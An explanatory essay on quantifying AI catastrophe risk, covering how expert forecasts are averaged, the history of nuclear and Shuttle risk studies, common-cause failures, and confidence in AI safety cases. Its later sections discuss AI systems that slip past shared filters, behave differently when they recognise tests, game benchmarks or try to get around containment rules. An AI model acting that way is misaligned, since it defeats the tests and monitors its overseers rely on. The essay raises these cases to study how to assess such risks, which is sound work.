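E stands for the mean. If X and Y are independent, their covariance is zero and the mean of their product is the product of their means, however uncertain each input is. Finding the mean of the product therefore doesn't require a simulation. After a commenter pointed out this equality, Bates multiplied the ordinary means of the six answers and got 9.74 per cent, compared with a mean of 9.65 per cent across the 5,000 simulated forecasts.

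The same survey therefore supports very different headlines.

| Way of combining the answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Shuffle answers between people and multiply, then take the ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
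| Shuffle answers between people and multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Part of the difference comes from the shuffling. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the six steps 10 per cent and another gives each 99 per cent. Their totals are one in a million and 94 per cent, with a mean of 47 per cent. If a simulation mixes their answers at random, the mean falls to 2.6 per cent, because most of the mixtures include several of the 10 per cent answers. Hardly any of the mixtures match what either forecaster believes.

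Bates called correlation the strongest argument against the method, but considered the correlations in the survey too weak to overturn the conclusion. Most were small, but the six steps form 15 pairs, and separating each respondent's answers across the steps cut the mean from 17.3 to 9.65 per cent.

A modeller may not want to keep all of the correlation between each expert's answers. Pessimists might give high answers throughout because they think alignment is hard, which affects several steps, and that correlation is real. But if some people simply like extreme numbers, shuffling the answers removes a correlation that reflects only habit. SaferAI's simulation keeps each expert's answers together by picking one expert per run and drawing every input from that expert's distributions, but it still draws each input independently.

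### Which average a decision needs

The rest of the difference comes from the choice of average. To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each of n probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. This average is very sensitive to probabilities near 0 or 1. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline estimate rose from 1.6 per cent to about 7 per cent.

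A commenter offered a bet that shows how the geometric mean of odds can mislead. You win $80 if two coins both land heads, and otherwise lose $20. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2 or 98 per cent of the time, and you think the two equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 per cent. The ordinary mean is 25 per cent, and at that chance the bet gains you $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9 per cent, at which the bet seems to lose you $11 on average. If you played many times, with a new second coin each time, you would win about 25 per cent of the games, matching the ordinary mean.

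The general rule follows from adding up the cases:

P(catastrophe) = P(world 1) × P(catastrophe | world 1) + P(world 2) × P(catastrophe | world 2) + …

The right-hand side is the mean risk across possible worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the expected loss is L times that mean, however the risk is distributed around it. A government therefore needs the mean if it must decide once, with what it knows now, whether a precaution would reduce expected losses by enough to justify its price. If 5 per cent of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50 per cent, those worlds contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so the overall probability can't be 1.6 per cent.

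The geometric mean of odds has performed well in some tests as a way of pooling several forecasters' answers to one question, where the aim is to find a single opinion that best represents the group. Bates chose it partly for that reason. But the essay also treats the 5,000 products as worlds that we might live in, and that reading calls for the ordinary mean. Much of the argument under the essay was about which average applied.

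Another problem with the median is that its direction depends on how the modeller words the steps. Suppose each of two steps has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with both values equally likely and drawn independently for each step.

| Structure | Possible risks | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs both steps | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 9% |
| Survival needs both steps | 19%, 91%, 91%, 99% | 75% | 91% |

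With no uncertainty and 0.5 for each step, the risk would be 25 per cent in the first case and 75 per cent in the second, the same as the means. Adding uncertainty lowers the median in the first case and raises it in the second. Anyone who treats the lower median as good news must treat the higher one as bad news, although in both cases the modeller has only become less sure. The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns the probability that the number of civilisations is zero, which uncertainty does change.

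Bates argued more convincingly that the spread matters to anyone who can learn more before acting. Suppose a careless electrician wired some of the houses in a neighbourhood. His houses have a 50 per cent chance of catching fire each year and the others have a 1 per cent chance, which averages out to 10 per cent. An owner who must buy insurance before finding out who wired the house should use the average, but one who can phone and ask should do that first, then either rewire the house or stop worrying. For AI, the essay recommends spending much more on finding out which kind of world we live in, and that advice doesn't depend on the 1.6 per cent figure.

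### When AI appeared to reduce the harm

SaferAI reports its results as arithmetic means. For each of its nine scenarios, it compared the expected annual loss without AI to the expected loss with the best AI systems of late 2025 and with a future system able to solve every test task. Expected losses rose in seven scenarios with the 2025 systems, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still with the future system. No single factor drove the increases across all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor.

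Murray and colleagues present these results as illustrations and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. In the one scenario that human experts judged, a minority of very large losses raised the mean so much that more than three-quarters of the simulated total losses fell below it. The experts also found those large losses the hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme damage separately, and add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

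In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the 2025 systems appeared to *lower* the expected loss. Both scenarios used simulated experts. Some of their written reasons support the result, since they thought current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. A few small reductions compound when the factors are multiplied together.

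The rest of the decrease came from the shape of the ranges. Some of SaferAI's baseline estimates had long upper tails, and the simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 100, with a mean of about 24. A simulated expert then decides that AI will attract a few more gangs and estimates 12, with a range of 8 to 16 and a mean of 12. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the expected number of gangs has halved, and so has the expected loss.

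The expert's answer reads as a prediction of more gangs, but the simulation converts it into a prediction of fewer because the expert left out the baseline's uncertainty about the upper end. SaferAI could avoid this by asking how much AI changes each input and scaling the whole baseline range by the answer. For a 20% increase, the range would become 6 to 120 and the mean would rise to 29.

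## What fault-tree practice learned in nuclear power and spaceflight

Nuclear engineers ran into the problem of dependent inputs long before anyone modelled AI risk. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, hired a contractor to calculate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The contractor put it between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The AEC never published the result. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the present regulator, the AEC attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating failures that share a cause.

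General Electric had tried earlier at the Hanford weapons reactors, where in 1953 its statistics director proposed examining each event in the chain leading to a disaster and combining the results. Within eight months the company saw that it couldn't get realistic figures. Nobody could imagine all the paths to failure, the failure records didn't suit the calculation, and neither the statisticians nor the reactor engineers knew the other's field.

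Regulators therefore managed without estimates of how likely each accident was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* sums up their approach as three Ds: design basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth. A designer took a list of credible accidents, such as the rupture of a major pipe, and showed that the plant could survive each one, with generous margins and several layers of protection.

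### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a new attempt. About 60 people worked on it for three years, and it cost about $4 million. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, and it published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

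Rasmussen's team used event trees to trace what could follow an initial failure, such as a burst pipe. They used data on pumps, pipes and valves, and on mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, to build fault trees for the safety systems. The trees let them estimate the probability of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, although none had happened in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation. They then worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

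| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The executive summary stated that a meteor was as likely to kill 1,000 Americans as 100 reactors were. It put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of about 5 either way, which gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 for a core melt.

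Operating experience could barely test these figures. Even if the true chance of a core melt had been 1 in 67 per reactor-year, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 200 reactor-years. The team's estimate was 300 times lower, and the only evidence for that difference came from the fault trees and the component data.

### What the Lewis committee found

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing the NRC, told the agency that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low but were "certain that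 the error bands are understated".

The committee found errors in both directions. The study might have missed accident sequences, it handled shared causes poorly, and it dismissed fires, earthquakes and human error as minor without enough justification. All of this would make the estimate too low. But the study also often used cautious values for uncertain inputs, as regulators do, and gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had done during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The committee had no way to weigh these errors against each other.

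One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below the upper limit implied by operating experience. By 1978, large American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which put that limit at around 1 in 100 per reactor per year.

The committee did not object to expert judgement in itself, and noted that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities that match the results very well over the long run. But the people who set those odds have watched thousands of races, while no expert has observed an AI catastrophe. The comparison therefore supports using judgement much more for steps in a risk model that resemble past events, such as phishing, than for the other steps.

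Lewis and colleagues also called the study inscrutable. They found it very hard to follow a calculation through the report. This severely hampered peer review, which they considered the only real check on work of this size.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an analysis from the nuclear industry, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small. The study's defenders and critics therefore agreed that the error bars were too small, but disagreed about whether reactors were safer or more dangerous than calculated.

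In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. In the same statement, it supported wider use of the study's method. Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer, sent the statement to an appeal board with a staff survey of how the agency had used the study. Staff had often mentioned the study but found only three uses that needed reconsidering.

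### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A cooling pump had failed, and the backup pumps did not deliver water because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and the control panel indicated that it had closed. While coolant escaped through the valve, operators misunderstood their instruments and shut down pumps the core needed.

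Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipes. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk, and the Lewis committee had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. An NRC account of the period describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the general name for the method, as "dead" for two months after the January statement.

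The accident supports the study's ranking of dangers more than its probabilities. Bartel notes that the team had not identified the actual sequence, in which operators misread a meter and so turned off pumps, and that Three Mile Island was a different make from the reactors the team had analysed. If the chance of a melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, American plants had only about a 2 per cent chance of having one in the roughly 400 reactor-years they had run by then. The accident therefore hardly confirms the estimate, though a single event can't refute it.

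A ranking of accident sequences can be right even when the probabilities are wrong, because an error that makes every sequence look ten times too unlikely leaves their order unchanged. An error that affects only some sequences can change the order. If analysts underestimate the probability of fires but not of leaks, they will rank fires too low, including fires like the one at Browns Ferry, which burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

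### Failures with a shared cause

Bartel's example of a common-cause failure is two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. The backup pumps at Three Mile Island were out of action for a similar reason.

The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s. Suppose each of two identical safeguards fails with probability q when needed, and a fraction β of those failures comes from causes that disable both. Then:

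P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If each safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If 10 per cent of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The second term adds less than one in a million, so both safeguards fail together about once in 10,000 demands.

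| Design | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure if 10% are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two safeguards, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three such safeguards | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two safeguards, each failing 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

A third copy of the same safeguard adds almost no protection. Cutting the share of failures that disable both safeguards at once from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the risk nearly as much as making both safeguards ten times as reliable, which is why engineers like to pair an electric pump with a steam-driven one.

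Rasmussen's team lacked good records of joint failures. In many cases they used a compromise that was not based on measurement, the geometric mean of the probabilities under full independence and full dependence. For two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands, those probabilities are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and their geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000.

Analysts later estimated β by pooling failures from many plants, since a single plant has too few. Pooling also helped operators find and remove shared causes. In a 2000 letter, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report*, the NRC's advisers cited a significant decline in the rate of common-cause failures.

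An average β can still mislead when one event is severe enough to make nearly every failure a shared one. At Fukushima in 2011, emergency power came on after the earthquake and cooled the reactors. The tsunami that followed was high enough to knock out nearly all of that power at once, and three cores melted.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Bartel recounts that NASA began using fault trees in the 1960s, got figures with very wide uncertainties, and started to move away from the method around the time the nuclear industry adopted it. NASA had no full probabilistic assessment of the Space Shuttle when *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing seven people.

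The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a Shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman observed that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also couldn't tell whether a claim in a NASA document, that the probability of success on a crewed mission was necessarily very close to 1, described the actual probability or what it ought to be.

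NASA had a 22 per cent chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 25 flights if the engineers were right, and a 0.025 per cent chance if the managers were. The loss of *Challenger* therefore favoured the engineers' figure over the managers' by a factor of about 900.

Even the engineers seem to have been optimistic. Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts reassessed its past flights using a full risk model that included faults discovered along the way. They put the chance of losing the crew at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The analysts knew what had destroyed *Challenger* and *Columbia*, and nobody could have drawn up the same list of faults in 1985.

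People in the same organisation gave estimates for the same machine that differed by a factor of 1,000. An outsider who heard only the two figures could not have told which to believe. Hearing the reasoning as well would have made the choice easier, because the managers' argument didn't refer to any part of the vehicle.

### How many meltdowns have there been?

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, enough to compare calculated event rates with observed ones, though the comparison depends on what counts as an event.

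| What counts | Events | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima, as one accident each | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, plus Chernobyl | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Every reactor that melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |

Critics of the industry prefer the higher counts. They argue that leaving out an accident because it was unusual makes the record look better than it is, since the next accident will be unusual too. All of these rates are above the 1 in 20,000 that Rasmussen's team calculated, and the highest is eight times that figure.

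Defenders reply that the study covered American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, Fermi 1 was an early experimental type, and Saint-Laurent's reactors were cooled by gas. Operators have also changed their plants after each accident, so an average over six decades is a poor guide to the risk today. Defenders count Fukushima once because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

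It is reasonable to count Fukushima as either three core melts or one accident, depending on the question. Three is the right count for estimating how many cores will melt, but one is right for testing whether the record contradicts the study, because standard tests treat events as independent and the three melts were not. With three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 2,300 reactor-years, a range that includes Rasmussen's figure. Counting five independent melts would narrow the range to between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 1,700, which excludes it.

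The fairest comparison uses only American reactors, which have had one such melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. That is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year, so half a century of operation is too short to show whether the 1975 estimate was right for the reactors it described.

### What practice changed

The failure that led to the accident at Three Mile Island had happened before at a reactor of the same make. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The core survived because the reactor was at low power and someone noticed the valve in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

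After 1979 the NRC began to analyse such precursors systematically. For each reported event, analysts take the safeguards that failed as given and calculate the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. Suppose that in one year 100 reactors have five events, each of which left a 1 in 1,000 chance of a core melt. Adding these up gives 0.005 expected melts for 100 reactor-years, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The estimate still depends on a model, but a much shorter one, because the first steps actually happened. Paté-Cornell gives the opposite example of BP, which ignored several near misses on a well in the Gulf of Mexico before it blew out in 2010.

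The NRC also began research on earthquakes, fires and human error to fill the gaps that the Lewis committee had identified. Its next large study, of five plants, was checked much more than the 1975 study. According to an NRC report, a first draft was released for public comment in 1987, and a substantially changed second draft followed in 1989 and went through two separate peer reviews. The final version, from 1990, gave results similar to those of 1975, though it found the plants somewhat safer, and it treated ranges of uncertainty as a main result.

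Regulators also changed how they used the numbers. The Lewis committee had advised against calculating absolute probabilities without adequate data, but thought the trees were still worth drawing because they show how accidents can unfold. In 1995 the NRC called for more use of probabilistic assessment to complement its fixed engineering rules, which don't depend on an accurate probability. Regulators require a containment building whether the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. The containment building at Three Mile Island held in nearly all the radioactivity.

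Touzet and colleagues found the same combination of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they surveyed, including aviation, finance and submarine operations. A regulator who also has fixed requirements can accept a probability that is wrong by a factor of ten more easily than one who relies on the probability alone.

### Which of these supports AI has

Fault trees work best on machines whose parts can be tested separately. An engineer can test a valve, record how often it sticks, and use that figure in the tree for any plant with the same valve. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors write that modern AI systems have no such parts, despite researchers' efforts to find them. They compare assessing one to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

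AI systems can also do harm without failing, for example by writing effective phishing emails for a gang. A fault tree that starts from a failure would miss this harm, but it covers most of the risk from a reactor, which is dangerous when something in it breaks.

AI developers can test a complete system thousands of times at little cost, which reactor engineers in 1975 could not do with core melts. Suppose a developer sends 10,000 harmful requests through two filters, and each filter misses 100. If the misses were independent, about one request would get past both. If 40 do, the developer has measured the dependence directly, and the real risk is 40 times what multiplication would suggest. Two filters built from the same underlying model could easily miss that many of the same requests.

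But the test measures the filters against a fixed set of requests. Unlike a burst pipe, which doesn't look for the weakest pump, a gang will search for one of the 40 requests that work and then use it repeatedly. An AI system trying to avoid its monitors could do the same. Paté-Cornell notes that test data are more valuable the more closely a test resembles real conditions, but a capable AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

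Operating experience with AI models is plentiful but soon out of date. A reactor runs for decades with much the same design, so a failure recorded in one decade is useful in the next, whereas developers replace their leading AI models within months. Rasmussen's team had a milder version of this problem with naval reactors. These had run for some 2,000 reactor-years by 1978, but Lewis and colleagues considered that experience of questionable relevance to commercial plants.

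Precursor tracking for AI has barely begun. Volunteers maintain an AI Incident Database, largely from news reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, though the law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. These reports could become AI's equivalent of nuclear precursors such as Davis-Besse. Analysts would also need to know how much the systems were used and which safeguards remained when each incident stopped to turn the reports into a rate, and developers publish little about either.

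Some AI risk models get independent review, but no regulator puts them through anything like the NRC's two rounds. Jackson and colleagues still list validation among the field's open problems, and they call for independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, which would let reviewers see more than the public does.

Fixed engineering rules are the hardest support to replace. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers can't give firm guarantees about systems they don't understand, and they call for more research into AI that can be proved safe. Simpler rules are available now, such as denying a system access to the internet or a bank account. Like a containment building, these rules don't depend on a probability. Unlike a reactor, however, an AI system may try to get around them.

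### Bands instead of points

Wisakanto and her co-authors respond to these gaps by asking for less precision. Their likelihood and severity bands may each span an order of magnitude, and reference examples help assessors apply them consistently. A software workbook combines the results into a report card.

To find scenarios, assessors take one feature of the system at a time, such as its planning ability, its knowledge of biology or its access to other software. They imagine that feature at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then consider how features might combine. The framework deliberately favours breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Rasmussen's team instead analysed two reactors in great detail and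 applied the results to 100.

A written record of the assessor's reasoning addresses the Lewis committee's complaint about inscrutability. For example, an assessor might put a scenario in a low band because two monitors would both have to miss it. If the assessor records that reason, a reviewer can ask whether the monitors use the same model, which the reviewer wouldn't know to ask if given only a probability.

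The tenfold bands are a weaker remedy for overconfidence. The Reactor Safety Study's range for a core melt spanned a factor of 25, and the Lewis committee was certain that this was too narrow. An assessor who puts a novel AI catastrophe in a single tenfold band is claiming more certainty than Rasmussen's team claimed about reactors. Wisakanto and her co-authors ask assessors to document their uncertainty at each step, and for many scenarios an honest assessor would record a range covering several bands.

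Probability bands also don't correct for shared causes. An assessor who multiplies two failure rates of 1 in 1,000 will choose the band around 1 in a million. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, the right band is the one around 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

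## Putting numbers on the claims of a safety case

A safety case is meant to persuade a developer's executives or a regulator that an AI model is safe enough to release. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or how severe a harm is. Engineers have nevertheless tried to put a probability on the safety case itself, to show how much a reader should trust its conclusion.

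A safety case starts from a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) divides the top claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" into two sub-claims. The first is that the system gives no real help to criminals who use conventional attacks, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

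Barrett and his co-authors expand the second part, using invented details. One sub-claim is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Another is that such an attack would do at most a billion dollars of damage in that time. The seven-day limit depends on three smaller claims, about monitoring, revising the safety case and an emergency shutdown procedure. The evidence for the last is a successful test of the procedure.

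Each division also needs an assumption that links the parts to the whole. For example, if taking the system offline involves three tasks that total seven days, it will be offline in seven days only if each task starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues write such assumptions into the argument so that a reviewer can challenge them. A reviewer might also notice that "no risk" in the top-level claim has become "less than a billion dollars in a week" further down, and that this limit doesn't account for deaths.

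### Two different probabilities

A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain is making a claim about the weather, and how far to trust her depends on her record. Barrett and colleagues use a similar comparison to separate the probability of harm, which can be part of a safety claim, from confidence in the argument for that claim.

Suppose a hospital's managers hear two arguments about the chance of losing its patient records this year. The first is that the chance is below 1 per cent, and a reviewer is 80 per cent confident that this argument is sound. The second is that the chance is below 5 per cent, and she is 98 per cent confident in it. For each argument, the managers need both the limit on the chance of loss and the reviewer's confidence. Her 20 per cent doubt about the first argument is the chance she gives to its being unsound, not the chance of losing the records. If it is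 unsound, the true chance of loss could be 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

A developer can often trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Few reviewers will be very confident that a system poses no cyber risk, but the weaker claim that damage above a certain amount has at most a certain probability is more believable. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method that Barrett and colleagues apply, recommend that anyone arguing for a particular probability of harm state it in the claim and justify it there.

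Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers can partly avoid judging how confident to be in their safety claims by following a standard, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics or DO-178C for aircraft software. These standards specify how much checking each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough checking.

### Five claims at 95 per cent

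Suppose a top claim needs five sub-claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each. If they are independent, her confidence in all five should be 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If she doesn't know how they depend on each other, she can say only this:

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75 ≤ P(all five are true) ≤ 0.95

The limits come from how much the sub-claims' failures overlap. Suppose there are 100 equally likely possibilities, and each of the five sub-claims is false in five of them. If no two sub-claims are false in the same possibility, the argument fails in 25 and holds in 75. If all the sub-claims are false in the same five, the argument holds in 95.

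Overlapping doubts therefore make a safety case more likely to hold when every claim must be true, but less likely to hold when the developer has several arguments and needs only one to be right. Similarly, two safeguards meant to back each other up are less reliable when the same cause can make both fail.

| Structure | Lowest possible confidence | If independent | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
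| Five claims at 95%, all necessary | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Twenty claims at 95%, all necessary | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| Two arguments at 90%, either one sufficient | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Barrett and colleagues tried both of the simpler calculations on a fragment of their safety case with seven components. The "product" method multiplies the confidences, and the "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one, which gives the lowest possible confidence. To reach 95 per cent for the fragment, either method needs about 99.3 per cent for every component. (Seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to 4.9 per cent.)

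They thought such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially for components that involve judgements about the future. A complete safety case would be harder still, because with 100 necessary components, each would need about 99.95 per cent. Few reviewers could say whether to assign 99.3 or 99.95 per cent to a claim about how staff behave in an emergency. A 95 per cent target is also modest if the harm is a catastrophe.

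Barrett and colleagues caution that the result assumes a chain of necessary, independent claims. A developer could raise confidence in a weak claim by supporting it with a second, different argument. Two independent arguments at 92 per cent each would give 99.4 per cent, enough for one of the seven components, but only if they share no assumptions.

### What a clean test record supports

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, and often the result is that nothing went wrong. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is:

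P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails in 0.3 per cent of trials has just under a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 independent trials without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. A clean record over 1,000 trials therefore supports a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

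| Trials with no failures | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | below about 3% |
| 1,000 | below about 0.3% |
| 10,000 | below about 0.03% |
| 3 million | below about 1 in a million |

The 95 per cent in this table describes how rarely the test would mislead someone if the rate were higher. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so a reviewer shouldn't use 95 per cent as that probability when multiplying together the probabilities of the claims in a safety case.

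A limit of 0.3 per cent is high for a widely used product. At a million requests a day, it allows 3,000 failures a day. Developers can run three million short exchanges with a chatbot, but if each trial is a task that takes an AI agent a day, three million trials need about 8,200 years of running time, divided among however many copies the developer can run.

Past events give even weaker support, because there are so few. In the example from Barrett and colleagues, the billion-dollar limit rests on the claim that no new type of attack has ever done more damage than this in the week after its detection. If there had been 30 such attacks, all within the limit, they would support only the claim that the chance of a new type exceeding it is below about 10 per cent. They would also provide little evidence about attacks that AI makes possible for the first time.

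The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand, and ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

Trlials don't reliably show how a model ordinarily behaves if it recognises tests and behaves better in them. If it recognises 990 of 1,000 trials, only the other ten show its ordinary behaviour. If it recognises every trial, even three million clean trials show only how it behaves in tests.

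Suppose a developer thinks a new model is 80 per cent likely to be safe, 10 per cent likely to misbehave openly and 10 per cent likely to misbehave only when it detects no sign of testing. A long run of clean trials practically rules out open misbehaviour. The chance that the model is safe rises to 89 per cent and the chance of hidden misbehaviour to 11 per cent, and another million clean trials would not change either figure.

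Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that "evaluation awareness", the ability to recognise a test, may be more common in its models than it believes. Anthropic thinks this only partly undermines its assessment of whether its models are aligned. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks evaluation awareness would undermine the assessment much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. The calculation above supports him. A safe model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, so the ability matters most when a model is unsafe, which is the case the assessment is supposed to detect.

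Training can make a test unrepresentative without any concealment. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

More tests of the same kind don't solve either problem. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

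P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose the claim is that a model can't carry out a certain attack, and a reviewer starts out 50 per cent confident that this is true. A model that can't carry out the attack always fails the test task, while a capable model fails it a quarter of the time, perhaps because the testers set it up badly. When the model fails, her confidence rises to 80 per cent. If a second test has the same fault in its set-up, the model will fail again whether or not it is capable, so her confidence stays at 80 per cent. If the second test has an unrelated fault that is equally common, the probability that the model fails is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and her confidence after a second failure rises to 0.8/0.85, or 94 per cent.

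### The dispute over confidence figures

In 2017 the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined methods engineers had proposed for calculating confidence in arguments like these. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway found that proponents seldom ran controlled experiments or checked the methods against past cases, and usually just presented an example in which the answer looked plausible. They showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system was fit for service.

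A rule for combining confidence scores can easily give a misleading result. Suppose a method averages a reviewer's confidence that each of 20 hazards is under control. If she gives 99 per cent to 19 of them and zero to the last, the average is 94 per cent, although the system has a hazard that nobody has dealt with. Multiplying the scores gives zero, which is better, but creates another problem. If the developer accidentally states the same claim twice in different words, and the reviewer gives it 90 per cent both times, the product is 81 per cent although she has no new doubts.

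Bloomfield and Rushby expect that these criticisms don't apply to Assurance 2.0. Reviewers first decide whether the argument is valid and whether the evidence for each claim is weighty enough. They calculate probabilities only for a case that passes, so a case with an uncontrolled hazard would fail before anyone took an average. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe their calculations as conservative. The sum of doubts, for instance, assumes the least favourable overlap between the doubts. But this protects only against mistakes about how the doubts depend on each other. If a reviewer assigns 99 per cent confidence to a claim that warrants 60, the overall confidence will be too high whichever rule she uses.

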